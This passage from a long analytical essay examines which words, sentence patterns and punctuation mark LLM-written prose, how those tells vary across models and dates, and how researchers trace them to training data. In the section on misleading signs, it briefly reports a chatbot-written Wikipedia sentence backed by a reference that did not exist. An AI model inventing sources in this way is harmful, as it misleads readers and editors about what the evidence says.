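Dellinger reports that Astra uses "does not establish" 275 times as often as Claude. This figure compares one model with another, so it isn't an over-use ratio. It would be high if Astra wrote the phrase constantly, but also if Claude almost never did.

Several of Astra's tells limit a claim. It writes "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5, which writes "the most powerful" 24 times as often as Astra. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (November 2026) complains of a similar habit in conversation, where models from both OpenAI and Anthropic add small reservations even when the right answer is a plain yes or no. In Horn's example, Opus 5.5 calls a claim literally wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. The complaint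 is one user's impression, without a count. The Graphite figures support it more for OpenAI's model than for Anthropic's, but they describe articles, and a model may well hedge more when it is answering someone.

Opus 5.5 also uses more customer-service language than Opus 5. Franzen reports a twelvefold rise in "is especially helpful" and an eightfold rise in "can help you".

### Sentence patterns

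A sentence pattern can stay the same even when all the words change, so it is harder to find with a word search. The ratio for "-ing" clauses below is Reinhart and colleagues' figure for all present participial clauses, not only those that end a sentence.

| Pattern | Invented example | Over-use ratio | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective framing | The library isn't just a building, it's a meeting place. | 12 (group of wordings) | GPT-6 Astra, 2026; ChatGPT since at least 2024 |
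| "More than a X" | The bakery is more than a shop. It is where the village meets. | 98 | Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026 |
| "Less like X and more like Y" | The meeting felt less like a debate and more like a rehearsal. | about 105 | Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
| Group of three | The new tram is quiet, clean and punctual. | – | ChatGPT and Claude, 2026 |
| Trailing "-ing" clause | The ferry added a morning sailing, reflecting growing demand. | 5.3 | GPT-4o, 2024; examples on Wikipedia from 2023 to 2026 |
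| "Serves as" for "is" | The hall serves as the town's polling station. | – | GPT and Gemini models |

Corrective framing takes several forms. Wikipedia's editors distinguish "not just X, but also Y", which keeps the first description and adds to it, from "not X, but Y", which rejects it. They report that a reversed form, "Y rather than X", is especially common in recent text. An example would be "The council treats the survey as a starting point rather than a verdict."

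Druck's figure of 12 for GPT-6 Astra covers a group of such wordings, including "rather than" and "not just". Astra used some individual wordings, such as "not simply as" and "rather than relying on", more than 100 times as often as people, according to Сизов. The group's ratio is lower because it depends mainly on the most common wordings, and people write "rather than" fairly often. The group must also include sentences that no reader would object to, such as "take the bus rather than the car". Neither figure is a good measure of how often a model writes "it's not X, it's Y".

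Сизов reports that Claude Opus 5.5 now avoids that form but still tends to write that something is more than X and then say what it is. It uses "is more than a" at 98 times the human rate, so a search for "it's not" alone would miss this kind of corrective framing. Claude Opus 5 used another variant, "less X, more Y". Comparisons of this form appeared at 82 times the human rate as a group, and "less like a _ and more like" at about 105 times.

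The Economist listed "not X but Y", "not only but also" and groups of three among the devices common in the models' writing. ChatGPT and Claude used more of them per 1,000 sentences than people or the other chatbots did. Counting per sentence may exaggerate the difference from people, because the newspaper also found that the models wrote longer sentences. If a model averages 25 words a sentence and a person 20, then 1,000 of the model's sentences contain 25% more text.

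*Artificial Epanorthosis* found early signs that models overuse corrective framing in some genres and underuse it in others (reported in Dolan 2026, *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*). A ratio from web articles may therefore not apply to fiction or speeches.

Groups of three are so common in human writing that a single one is no evidence of LLM writing. Wikipedia's editors give them more weight where few people use rhetoric, such as in the short note that explains an edit.

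A trailing "-ing" clause usually adds an interpretation to a plain fact. In the ferry example, the first half reports a timetable change, and the second adds a reason the writer may not have checked. Chatbots that can search the web sometimes credit such interpretations to a named source, whether or not the source contains them. In July 2026 a Wikipedia contributor posted a chatbot's three "neutral" paraphrases of a sentence about a singer on the cover of a record catalogue. All three ended with clauses about the image the record company wanted to project, which began with "reflecting", "underscoring" and "highlighting".

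The phrase "serves as" is a tell partly because it replaces the common word "is". One edit from 2023 changed a statement that a gallery "is" an association's exhibition arm to say that it "serves as" the association's exhibition space. It also replaced "There are four individual gallery spaces" with a sentence saying that the gallery "features" them. Wikipedia's signs of AI writing include this pattern partly because a study of academic prose found that the use of "is" and "are" fell by more than 10% in 2023, after years of little change. When GPT-3.5 revised sentences in 10,000 abstracts for the same study, both words became less frequent, which makes it more plausible that chatbots caused the decline.

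### Punctuation and layout

The em dash is the best-known punctuation tell, as in "The harbour has one crane — and it is broken." It is now little help in identifying text from the newest models. GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and 95% less often than GPT-5. These figures imply that GPT-5 uses them about 2.4 times as often as people did before ChatGPT.

GPT-5's articles can't have used a dash in almost every sentence, as The Economist recalls ChatGPT doing until recently. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, which Druck describes as similar to the human rate. If people used about three per 1,000 words, GPT-5 used about seven, or one every 140 words. Sentences in The Economist's collection average about 21 words, and at that length GPT-5 would have used one dash every six or seven sentences.

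Both studies found that ChatGPT now uses few em dashes, but they disagree about Claude. The Economist found that Claude was the only chatbot to use more of them than human writers, whereas Druck found that Claude Opus 5 was close to the human rate. Different baselines may explain this. Druck used web articles that Graphite had selected, while The Economist used its own articles and checked against other newspapers, CNN and novels. If journalists use fewer dashes than web writers, the same output from Claude would be close to Druck's baseline but above The Economist's.

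There are other possible reasons. Druck's definition of an em dash includes the double hyphen, which would raise the human rate if people type double hyphens more often than models do. A model may also use more dashes when it writes a newspaper article than when it writes a how-to page. The Economist doesn't name the version of Claude it tested, which may not have been Opus 5. Running the same version on both sets of articles would distinguish between these explanations.

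Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 5.5, made both findings out of date. It uses 0.015 em dashes per 1,000 words, or about one every 67,000 words. The Economist reported in July that Claude still over-used the dash, but by late September that was not true of the new model.

The Economist suggests looking for a lack of punctuation instead. The chatbots it tested used fewer commas and semicolons than people and hardly any parentheses. The newspaper attributes this partly to longer sentences and partly to the absence of quotations from experts. But the test itself may explain the missing quotations, because a model working from a summary without web access has few real quotations to use, whereas a journalist has interviewed people.

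Other observers describe short sentences. Wikipedia's editors associate text from mid-2026 onwards with more full stops and commas and with sentences of 8 to 20 words. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) says that Claude favours short, punchy sentences, and gives an example in which a two-word question about menus gets a three-word answer. The Economist, by contrast, found that short, punchy statements rarely interrupted the models' paragraphs. Timing may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after The Economist's article. Genre may also matter, since cmart's examples come from a software guide and a company blog. Sentence length is a poor tell until someone measures it by model version and genre.

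Layout can give better evidence on Wikipedia. Chatbots often format text in Markdown, a notation that puts asterisks around bold words and Wikipedia does not use. Stray asterisks therefore suggest that someone pasted text from a chatbot. The editors also look for headings with every main word capitalised, bold type scattered through a paragraph, and lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon. Emoji in front of headings were common in 2025 and have become rarer. Most of these signs would be much weaker evidence on a company blog, where people have long formatted text this way.

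### Inflated importance

Models often claim that an ordinary subject is important, as in "The school opened in 1962, marking a turning point in the region's history." Wikipedia's "Signs of AI writing" quotes a real edit that described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Their articles about animals and plants dwell on the wider ecosystem and conservation, even when nobody has assessed the species or is trying to protect it. They may present the origin of a town's name as evidence of its people's lasting resilience.

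The editors attribute the habit to the way models predict text. Specific facts are rare in training data, and general praise of famous people is common, so a model tends to replace a fact with praise. Their example is an "inventor of the first train-coupling device" who becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". This is plausible, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model's output would contain more praise than its training text.

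The wording LLMs use to make a subject sound important has changed over time. In 2023 and 2024, a town might be "nestled" in a valley with a "rich cultural heritage". By 2025, chatbot text more often cited press coverage as evidence of importance, for instance by saying that national newspapers had profiled someone or that a shopping centre maintained "a strong digital presence". Remarks about an "active social media presence" were fairly rare on Wikipedia before about 2024. In mid-2026, Wikipedia editors noticed model output that explained why a distinction was important, often alongside disclaimers about what the sources contained. Opus 5.5 uses the plainer phrases "this matters" and "why _ matters" for the same purpose.

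In an older formula, an article ends with the subject's difficulties ("Despite its success, the market faces several challenges"), usually followed by a hopeful sentence about future plans. The editors stress that mentioning challenges is normal and that the sign is this rigid sequence.

A related tell is what Anthropic calls mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do, as in the invented example "The budget is a quilt stitched from old promises." Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 topics for mannered prose, on a scale from 0 to 100. Human articles averaged 6.65, GPT-6 Astra's 7.91, Claude Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Claude Opus 5's own 16.75. A model's judgement of style is less reliable than a count, and Claude may recognise some kinds of flourish better than others. Its scores evidently weren't biased in its own favour, though, since its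 articles averaged about 2.5 times the human score.

### How models differ

Model families differ enough for a program to tell them apart. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, a classifier used characteristic word choices to identify, with 97% accuracy, which of five models had written a text (guessing would give 20%). The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when telling two models apart (guessing would give 50%).

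The Graphite studies show some of the differences between recent models:

| Model | Characteristic wording | Em dashes compared with people | Mannered prose compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "rather than", "not simply", "need not" | 88% fewer | 1.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | "single most", "is genuinely" | about the same | 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters", "can help you" | almost none | 1.6 times |
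| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "furthermore" | far fewer | about 2.5 times |

Gemini also uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people do. These studies don't cover Grok, but Wikipedia's editors find that it overuses scientific-sounding words such as "causal", "empirical" and "correlate". They also cite research on models from late 2024 and early 2025, in which ChatGPT and Grok wrote longer answers than Gemini and Claude and were more likely to place a subject in a broader context.

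A style can also pass from one company's models to another's. In cmart's view, Kimi K3, a Chinese model, sounds like Claude because its developers trained it partly on Claude's output, a practice known as distillation. The post gives no measurements. If cmart is right, text with Claude's tells may have come from a different model. A person who reads a lot of Claude's prose could also pick up its tells.

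### Signs that mislead

Wikipedia's editors list several popular signs of LLM writing that they consider ineffective. These include perfect grammar, since many people write well, and a mixture of casual and formal language, since several editors may have worked on the same page. They also reject "bland" and "fancy" prose as evidence. The Economist, however, tells readers to look for bland, pretentious writing full of Latinate words.

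The Economist and Wikipedia's editors may both be right about their own task, since The Economist compared large collections of text and a Wikipedia editor has to judge one page. The editors argue that models overuse particular words, many of them formal, and that a text can be formal without using any of them.

The editors also list wording that suggests a human author, such as "wrote" where a chatbot might put "authored", or "tried" for "attempted". People also use "very", "perhaps" and wordy phrases such as "the fact that" more often than chatbots do. The list includes superlatives such as "one of the best", but these are a doubtful sign outside Wikipedia. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* found "one of the most" about three times as often in its model texts as in its human ones, and Claude's articles use many more superlatives than Astra's. Superlatives may still suggest a human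 author on Wikipedia, where chatbots imitate the tone of an encyclopedia.

Readers also make errors by trusting their own judgement. The editors cite a 2025 study of German theses in which people recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. They warn that false accusations can drive away new contributors.

Finally, they ask editors not to treat the signs as the thing to fix. Deleting "underscores" from a paragraph makes it look more human but no more accurate. In August 2025, an editor wrote that news reports had mentioned an Adelaide restaurant, "underscoring" its role as a well-known late-night venue, but the reference for that sentence did not exist. Improving only the wording would have made the invented source harder to notice.

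### Why a list needs a date

"Delve" is the clearest case of a tell that has faded. According to Wikipedia's editors, it was most common in 2023 and early 2024, became less frequent later in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025. Some signs are older. Early chatbots often ended a section with "In summary", and they gave the date of their "last knowledge update", which marks text from 2022 and 2023.

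Well-known tells have weakened across model families. Druck measured how strongly 11 of them distinguished model articles from human ones, and their average strength fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the family. GPT-6 Astra now uses words such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than human writers do, so if a text must be by either Astra or a person, such words would be weak evidence that a person wrote it.

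New tells have replaced them. Druck found about 3,700 in Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. If each list had 3,700 entries, about 2,300 would be shared and about 1,400 would be unique to each model. Some of this turnover comes from the threshold, because a phrase that slips from 2.1 times the human rate to 1.9 drops off the list even though its use has hardly changed. Other changes are much too large for the threshold to explain. Sol writes "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra writes "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

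Franzen's total for the Claude models falls slowly, from 3,746 tells for Opus 4 to 3,059 for Opus 4.6, 2,666 for Opus 5 and 2,548 for Opus 5.5. Although the total fell by only 4% between the last two versions, the wording changed considerably. The em dash almost disappeared, and "is genuinely" fell to a twenty-sixth of its earlier rate.

The Economist says that models are becoming more like people overall with every update, while Wikipedia's editors cite Graphite to say that they aren't. Graphite's figures don't support either claim for all models. They measure divergence, the overall difference between how often a model and people use each word, so a lower score means more human word use. Claude's score fell from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5, while GPT's rose from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in GPT-6 Astra. The measure covers only single words, so it can't detect a sentence pattern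 built from common ones, such as "is more than a".

Anyone checking a text therefore needs a list from the time it was written. Wikipedia's editors keep outdated signs under a separate heading because there are still old machine-written edits to find. For new edits, they named the most common signs as of October 2026: leftover Markdown, machine-written notes explaining an edit, disclaimers about sources, vague claims of connection between topics, and stock emphasis on press coverage.

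## Tracing a phrase to journalism and other sources in the training data

Proponents of the journalism hypothesis usually state it in general terms. Bestvater and colleagues write that some types of writing are "overrepresented" in training. They give the em dash as an example because "lots of journalistic and academic writing" uses it, but they don't measure how often either genre uses the dash or how much of each genre the training data contains.

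Some media commentators trace phrases such as "quietly" and "more interesting than you think" to the click-driven journalism of the 2010s. On their account, sites such as BuzzFeed learned by trial and error which headlines drew readers, other publishers copied the formulas in enormous quantities, and models picked them up from the web. But articles of this kind were already all over the web when developers collected data for the first chatbots, and Wikipedia's editors list "quietly" as a tell only from mid-2026. If the word came from headlines, something else must have determined when models began to overuse it.

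Researchers can test claim 1 by comparing the phrase's rate in news with its rate in books, academic writing and general web text. They can also search an open training corpus for the phrase and sort the hits by type of site, which shows how much of the model's exposure to the phrase came from journalism.

### Comparing genres

Juzek and Ward counted their 21 suspicious words in four collections of mostly human text and in abstracts that two OpenAI models wrote from summaries of biomedical papers. Five of the words show how much the genres differ (occurrences per million words):

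| Word | News and transcripts | Preprint abstracts | Biomedical abstracts | Wikipedia | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boasts | 14.11 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 1.48 | 5.37 | 0.61 |
| groundbreaking | 5.91 | 2.47 | 1.02 | 2.26 | 38.92 | 17.56 |
| delves | 0.79 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| intricate | 4.79 | 17.87 | 6.22 | 2.13 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
| underscores | 1.90 | 4.95 | 4.91 | 0.90 | 60.39 | 1,048.94 |

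"Boasts" fits the journalism hypothesis well. It is 88 times as common in the news collection as in biomedical abstracts. ChatGPT-3.5 used it 34 times as often as biomedical researchers did, but less than half as often as it appears in the news collection. A model that mixed some newspaper vocabulary into its abstracts would use the word at an intermediate rate like this.

"Delves" doesn't fit an origin in journalism, because it is rare in news and four times as common in preprint abstracts from arXiv, a repository for physics, mathematics and computing. Of the 21 words, 13 are most common in preprint abstracts and only five in news: "boasts", "delved", "delving", "groundbreaking" and "showcases". Two are most common in biomedical abstracts, and "garnered" is most common in Wikipedia.

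The preprint figures may be too high, however, because that collection runs to August 2024 and includes some chatbot text. If only 1.5% of it came from chatbots that used "delves" at ChatGPT-3.5's rate, that text would account for about 2.7 of the 3.2 occurrences per million. The results also depend on which words are compared. Juzek and Ward took theirs from scientific abstracts, and a list taken from chatbot-written feature articles might contain more words typical of news.

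The best figure for the em dash comes from *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, a student article by Lia Erisson for the McGill Office for Science and Society. Erisson found 1,622 em dashes per million words in OpenWebText, an open training corpus that contains a lot of news, but she had no figure for COCA, the collection of contemporary American English she used for comparison. She also compared a set of words, which were often slightly more frequent in OpenWebText. The small gap is only weak evidence against the journalism hypothesis, because COCA also contains newspapers and magazines.

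Bestvater and colleagues' counts give a rough baseline for the dash. In their two samples from 2023, recently published web pages had between 420 and 580 em dashes per million words. OpenWebText's rate is about three to four times as high, as the hypothesis predicts. But the two counts may define words and dashes differently, and OpenWebText also contains blogs and sports sites, so the comparison can't show that journalists supplied the dashes. Journalists' dashes also wouldn't be enough to explain the models' output, since GPT-5 uses roughly 7,000 per million words, more than four times OpenWebText's rate.

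### Searching a training corpus

A training corpus is too large to read through for each query. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solve this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus. Take the five-word corpus "the pump and the pipe". Starting from each word in turn and reading to the end gives five strings, which sort alphabetically as follows:

1. and the pipe
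2. pipe
3. pump and the pipe
4. the pipe
5. the pump and the pipe

All the strings that begin with "the" are now next to each other. To count the word, the program finds the first and last of them, at positions 4 and 5, and gets two. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, so even a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 halvings. Infini-gram takes less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase of any length in a corpus of that size. A public web page searches four open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which total about 5 trillion tokens.

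The engine finds exact sequences, so someone tracing "delves" must also search for "Delves", "delve" and "delving". It can also combine search terms, for example to find documents that contain "it's" and either "isn't just" or "is not just". The results are only candidates for corrective framing, because the two parts may be paragraphs apart. Corpus sizes are usually given in tokens, so dividing a phrase's count by corpus size usually gives a rate per token rather than per word.

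A raw count shows only that the phrase is present. Fifty thousand hits could come from newspapers, or from one product description repeated on thousands of shopping pages. To test whether the phrase comes from journalism, a researcher has to take a random sample of the hits, check the source of each page, and compare journalism's share of the hits with its share of the corpus.

Another tool starts from the model's answer and looks for passages that it shares with the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

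1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch may not continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Multiply together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest results. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each stretch.
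4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely they match the prompt and the answer.

For one version of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds. When the model wrote a Tolkien-style story, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

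Step 2 makes OLMoTrace a poor tool for tracing many tells. A short phrase such as "it's not just a" contains only very common words, so the program will normally discard it in favour of longer or rarer stretches. A stock phrase may survive if it is attached to an unusual fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, gives an example in which a biography of Celine Dion yields the match "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The opening is a stock phrase in celebrity profiles, but the year probably helped the match pass the filter.

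Because a match can't continue past a full stop, OLMoTrace also can't match a two-sentence corrective framing ("It isn't a tool. It's a revolution.") as a whole. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the answer. For a common phrase, it displays ten documents chosen at random from what may be thousands.

### Tracing a sentence pattern

Exact matching fails when the words change but the pattern stays the same. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with program code. Renaming the variables interrupted the match at each new name, so OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many documents shared. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Corrective framing poses the same problem because each writer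 fills the pattern with new nouns.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, avoided this problem by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. "A humorous insight into the perceived class" gives the same sequence, although the two phrases share only the word "a". The researchers called a sequence of four to eight such labels a template if it recurred often in a collection of texts.

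Models rely heavily on templates. When Shaib and colleagues had several models summarise film reviews, an average of 95% of the summaries contained at least one six-label template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. The gap was much smaller for systematic reviews of medical research (88% against 83%), which people also write to a formula. Changing the sampling settings made little difference to the film summaries.

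The researchers then searched the pre-training data of OLMo-7B Instruct, an open model, for the model's templates. They labelled a random sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common six-label sequences. The list contained 75% of the model's templates, but only 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The median template ranked about 338th in frequency, compared with 9,651st for the median non-template.

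Templates also appeared early in training. The first saved version of the model, after 4 billion tokens, already predicted templated text better than other text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was about 200 for templates and 500 for the rest. Later training therefore didn't introduce most of these patterns.

This is good evidence that models learn their sentence patterns in pre-training, but weaker evidence about why they overuse them. Templates are frequent by definition, and patterns that are common in one collection of English tend to be common in others. The random sequences in the comparison were rarer to begin with. A stronger control would use templates from human summaries, which might appear in the pre-training data as often. Shaib and colleagues also searched the whole corpus, so their result doesn't show whether the patterns came from newspapers,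 forums or textbooks.

Their method could still test the journalism hypothesis for corrective framing. "It's not a tool, it's" is eight labels long if the comma counts as one and each "it's" as two. A researcher could count that sequence separately in the news articles, shop pages and blogs of an open corpus. Labels alone can't distinguish "not" from other adverbs, so the search would have to require that word but allow any noun.

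### How much journalism the corpora hold

The clearest case of a corpus that favoured journalism is WebText, which OpenAI built for GPT-2 in 2019. It collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. OpenAI never released the corpus, so researchers study OpenWebText, an imitation of it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, list its ten largest sites:

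| Site | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| BBC | 1.5% |
| The Guardian | 1.5% |
| The Washington Post | 1.2% |
| The New York Times | 1.1% |
| Reuters | 1.1% |
| HuffPost | 0.96% |
| CNN | 0.93% |
| CBC | 0.89% |
| Daily Mail | 0.77% |
| go.com (home of ABC News and ESPN) | 0.63% |

Together they supply 10.6% of the documents, so journalism's total share is certainly more than a tenth. Finding out how much more would require sorting the smaller sites. Gururangan and colleagues write that mainstream news makes up the overwhelming majority of the corpus, but this list doesn't establish that. They also name blogging platforms, sports sites and technology news among the most common sources.

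C4, which Google made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, is more varied. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times* and Al Jazeera among its 25 largest sites, along with Wikipedia and several scientific publishers. The largest site was Google's patent search, and another patent site was in the top ten. People don't usually attribute the style of chatbot prose to patents, so a large share of a corpus isn't enough to give a genre a visible influence on style.

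C4's cleaning rules also count against the clickbait theory. They removed every line that didn't end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop or question mark. Most headlines don't end in one, so C4 would have lost them and kept the articles underneath. The formulas could still have reached a model through headlines phrased as questions, the opening sentences of articles, or corpora with other rules.

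The technical appendix to News/Media Alliance's *How the pervasive copying of expressive works* (2023) reports that training datasets over-weight publishers' content by a factor of between 5 and almost 100 compared with Common Crawl. This is the most quoted estimate of such favouritism, but the Alliance has an interest in the result. It represents more than 2,200 publishers and supported the researchers who wrote the appendix, and the paper argues that AI companies infringe copyright and should pay for licences.

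The estimate depends on 16 websites that members of the Alliance volunteered. Together, these sites accounted for 0.02% of the web addresses in a 2021 Common Crawl snapshot, 0.15% in C4, 1.8% in OpenWebText and 1.97% in OpenWebText2, a later and larger collection of pages linked from Reddit. The factor of almost 100 therefore comes from a dataset built from Reddit links, and the factor for C4 is far lower.

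A single publication accounts for two-thirds of the sample's addresses in OpenWebText. The other 15 make up about 0.6% of the corpus, compared with 1.8% for all 16. Two of the 16 had a smaller share of OpenWebText than of Common Crawl. Selection through Reddit evidently favours well-known titles that people share, and does little or nothing for some others. Part of the increase in C4 may be unrelated to quality or popularity, because C4 keeps only English pages, which raises the share of any publisher that writes in English.

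The direction of the Alliance's result is still credible, because Gururangan and colleagues, who had no commercial interest in licensing news, found the same preference for large news sites in OpenWebText. But a factor calculated from volunteered sites can't be applied to journalism as a whole, and counting addresses ignores article length.

### Filters that reward newspaper-like prose

Developers can also favour journalism without choosing any news sites. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to recognise good text and used it to filter Common Crawl. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the program from OpenAI's description. They used equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as examples of good text, and unfiltered web pages for contrast. The program learned which words and short phrases distinguished the two groups, and could then score any document for quality.

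They tested it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Professional news scored higher than the students' work, as one would expect from the examples. Among the students' opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

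The score had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources scored equally well, and among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored worse than novels and non-fiction. So such a filter selects text that resembles professional news in subject and style, whether or not it is accurate. It would also tend to give lower scores to headlines and articles that address the reader as "you", which is further evidence against the clickbait theory.

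Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the journalism in a web crawl but only 20% of everything else. If journalism makes up 5% of the crawl, its share of the remaining text rises to 0.03 ÷ 0.22, or about 14%. A phrase that occurs 30 times per million words in journalism and three times per million elsewhere would rise from 4.4 to 6.7 per million in the training data. The phrase becomes only about 50% more common, although journalism's share nearly triples. Even if the corpus were all journalism, the rate would be 30 per million.

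The corpora described above date from 2019 to 2021, and little is known about the data behind current commercial models. According to the appendix to the Alliance's paper, nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the leading models of 2023 were trained on. By September 2023, OpenWebText2 and the Pile, an open corpus that included it, were no longer available for download. More is known about Olmo 3's data, but its quality filter was trained on other kinds of examples, so it may select quite different text from GPT-3's filter.

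Outsiders can still test whether a closed model was trained on particular newspapers. The Alliance's researchers gave GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 the first five words of a standard notice that the *New York Times* prints below opinion pieces, and both supplied the next 16. GPT-4 was also about 45% better at filling in a missing name in a news sentence when the prompt identified the publication. Such tests confirm that the training data included news, but they can't measure how much. A notice that appears on thousands of pages is also much easier to memorise than an ordinary sentence.

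### Other possible sources

Academic writing is at least as likely a source of the early vocabulary tells as journalism, since most of the words Juzek and Ward studied were most common in abstracts. It also makes up a substantial part of some training corpora, including Olmo 3's.

Books are a plausible source of the em dash and of words such as "tapestry". The training data for Google's early language model BERT included 7,185 self-published novels, and the Pile included a much larger collection with a lot of romance and mystery. Reinhart and colleagues also observed that many of the words GPT-4o overuses would pass unnoticed in fiction. But if the dash came from old digitised books, one would expect chatbots to use semicolons often too, and those that The Economist tested used fewer semicolons than people. Olmo 3 could be used to test the idea, because its main training mixture has no separate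 category for books apart from Wikibooks. If it produces the same tells at the same rates, a large supply of novels isn't necessary to produce them.

Wikipedia contributes very little of Olmo 3's text directly, but it could have more influence through quality filters that use it as a model of good prose. Of the 21 words Juzek and Ward counted, however, only "garnered" was most common in Wikipedia, and it was only slightly more common there than in news.

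Marketing copy is the strongest alternative to journalism as the source of corrective framing and of some words that look journalistic. Hotels and estate agents write that a property "boasts" a sea view, and none of the four collections separates that kind of text from the rest. Some websites also mix the two genres, such as Fool.com, one of C4's 25 largest, which publishes stock analysis and sells investment advice. Genre counts depend on whether its pages are classed as journalism or marketing, so researchers need written rules for such cases before they start counting.

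### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," an error found in scientific papers, has been traced almost completely. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is standard. In November 2022, a Russian chemist commented on the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for discussing published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, then found more examples through Google Scholar, mostly in papers with authors from Iran. By early 2025 there were nearly two dozen, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. The publisher Elsevier defended the wording, which had appeared in a paper whose senior author was one of its editors.

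Retraction Watch reports Magazinov's suggestion that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" began with a 1959 article about bacterial cell walls, printed in two columns. Gizmodo explains that software apparently read straight across both columns, joining "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". ZME Science describes a second source, two faulty translations from Farsi, where the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost the same.

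Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the error into language models. GPT-3 produced the phrase but older models did not, which gave the researchers an approximate date for its arrival. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. From what is known of GPT-3's training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase probably came in through Common Crawl, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. Common Crawl is a plausible route for such errors because Dodge and colleagues found scanned and machine-translated patents in C4, a dataset Google made from Common Crawl.

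The researchers could trace the phrase because almost nobody would write it independently, so each appearance can be traced to a small number of documents. They could also compare models from before and after the phrase entered the data. "It's not just a" can't be traced this way, because millions of people have written it and every large corpus contains it. Two parts of the trace remain uncertain, since the 1959 origin is a conjecture and the researchers can't inspect GPT-3's training data. In the extract that Information for Practice reprints, they note that copyright takedowns have hindered attempts to reconstruct such datasets.

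*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) measures how often a name appeared in both the training data and the model output. A model that wrote synthetic training documents kept inventing the same expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez. In four of the five document sets, she appeared in 24.6% to 56% of the documents. The researchers then compared each model trained on these documents with its original version, using a method that brings out what the extra training added. In the resulting output, her name appeared at 0.31 to 1.02 times its rate in the documents. The source was synthetic data rather than journalism, but the result fits simple copying, in which a phrase appears in the output about as often as in the training data, or less often.

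### From presence to excess

Many tells are far more common in model output than in the training data, as far as anyone can measure. "Delves" was 57 times as frequent in ChatGPT-3.5's output as in the preprint abstracts, the collection where it was most common, and 232 times as frequent as in the news collection. No mixture of the four collections can have a higher rate than the abstracts alone, so adding more news to the training data would not close the gap. Juzek and Ward therefore found no sign that training data causes the excess.

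A small genre outside these collections might still use "delves" that often. Book blurbs of 150 words, for example, would reach 183 per million words if the word appeared once in every 36 blurbs, which isn't far-fetched. It would be worth searching an open corpus for such a genre, but finding one wouldn't explain why a model writes scientific abstracts in the style of blurbs.

The differences between models are even harder to trace to a source. In abstracts based on the same summaries, GPT-4o mini used "underscores" 17 times as often as ChatGPT-3.5 and "delves" almost 90% less often. The prompts differed slightly, but a spot check on GPT-4o with a plainer prompt gave similar results. The amount of old newspaper text on the web can't have changed nearly that much between the two models.

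## Finding the training stage that amplifies a phrase

To test claim 3, a researcher has to measure how often a phrase appears in training text of the same genre, in the base model's output, and in the finished model's output. The table uses invented rates per million words to show how to read the results.

| Phrase | Training text | Base model | Finished model | What the rates suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
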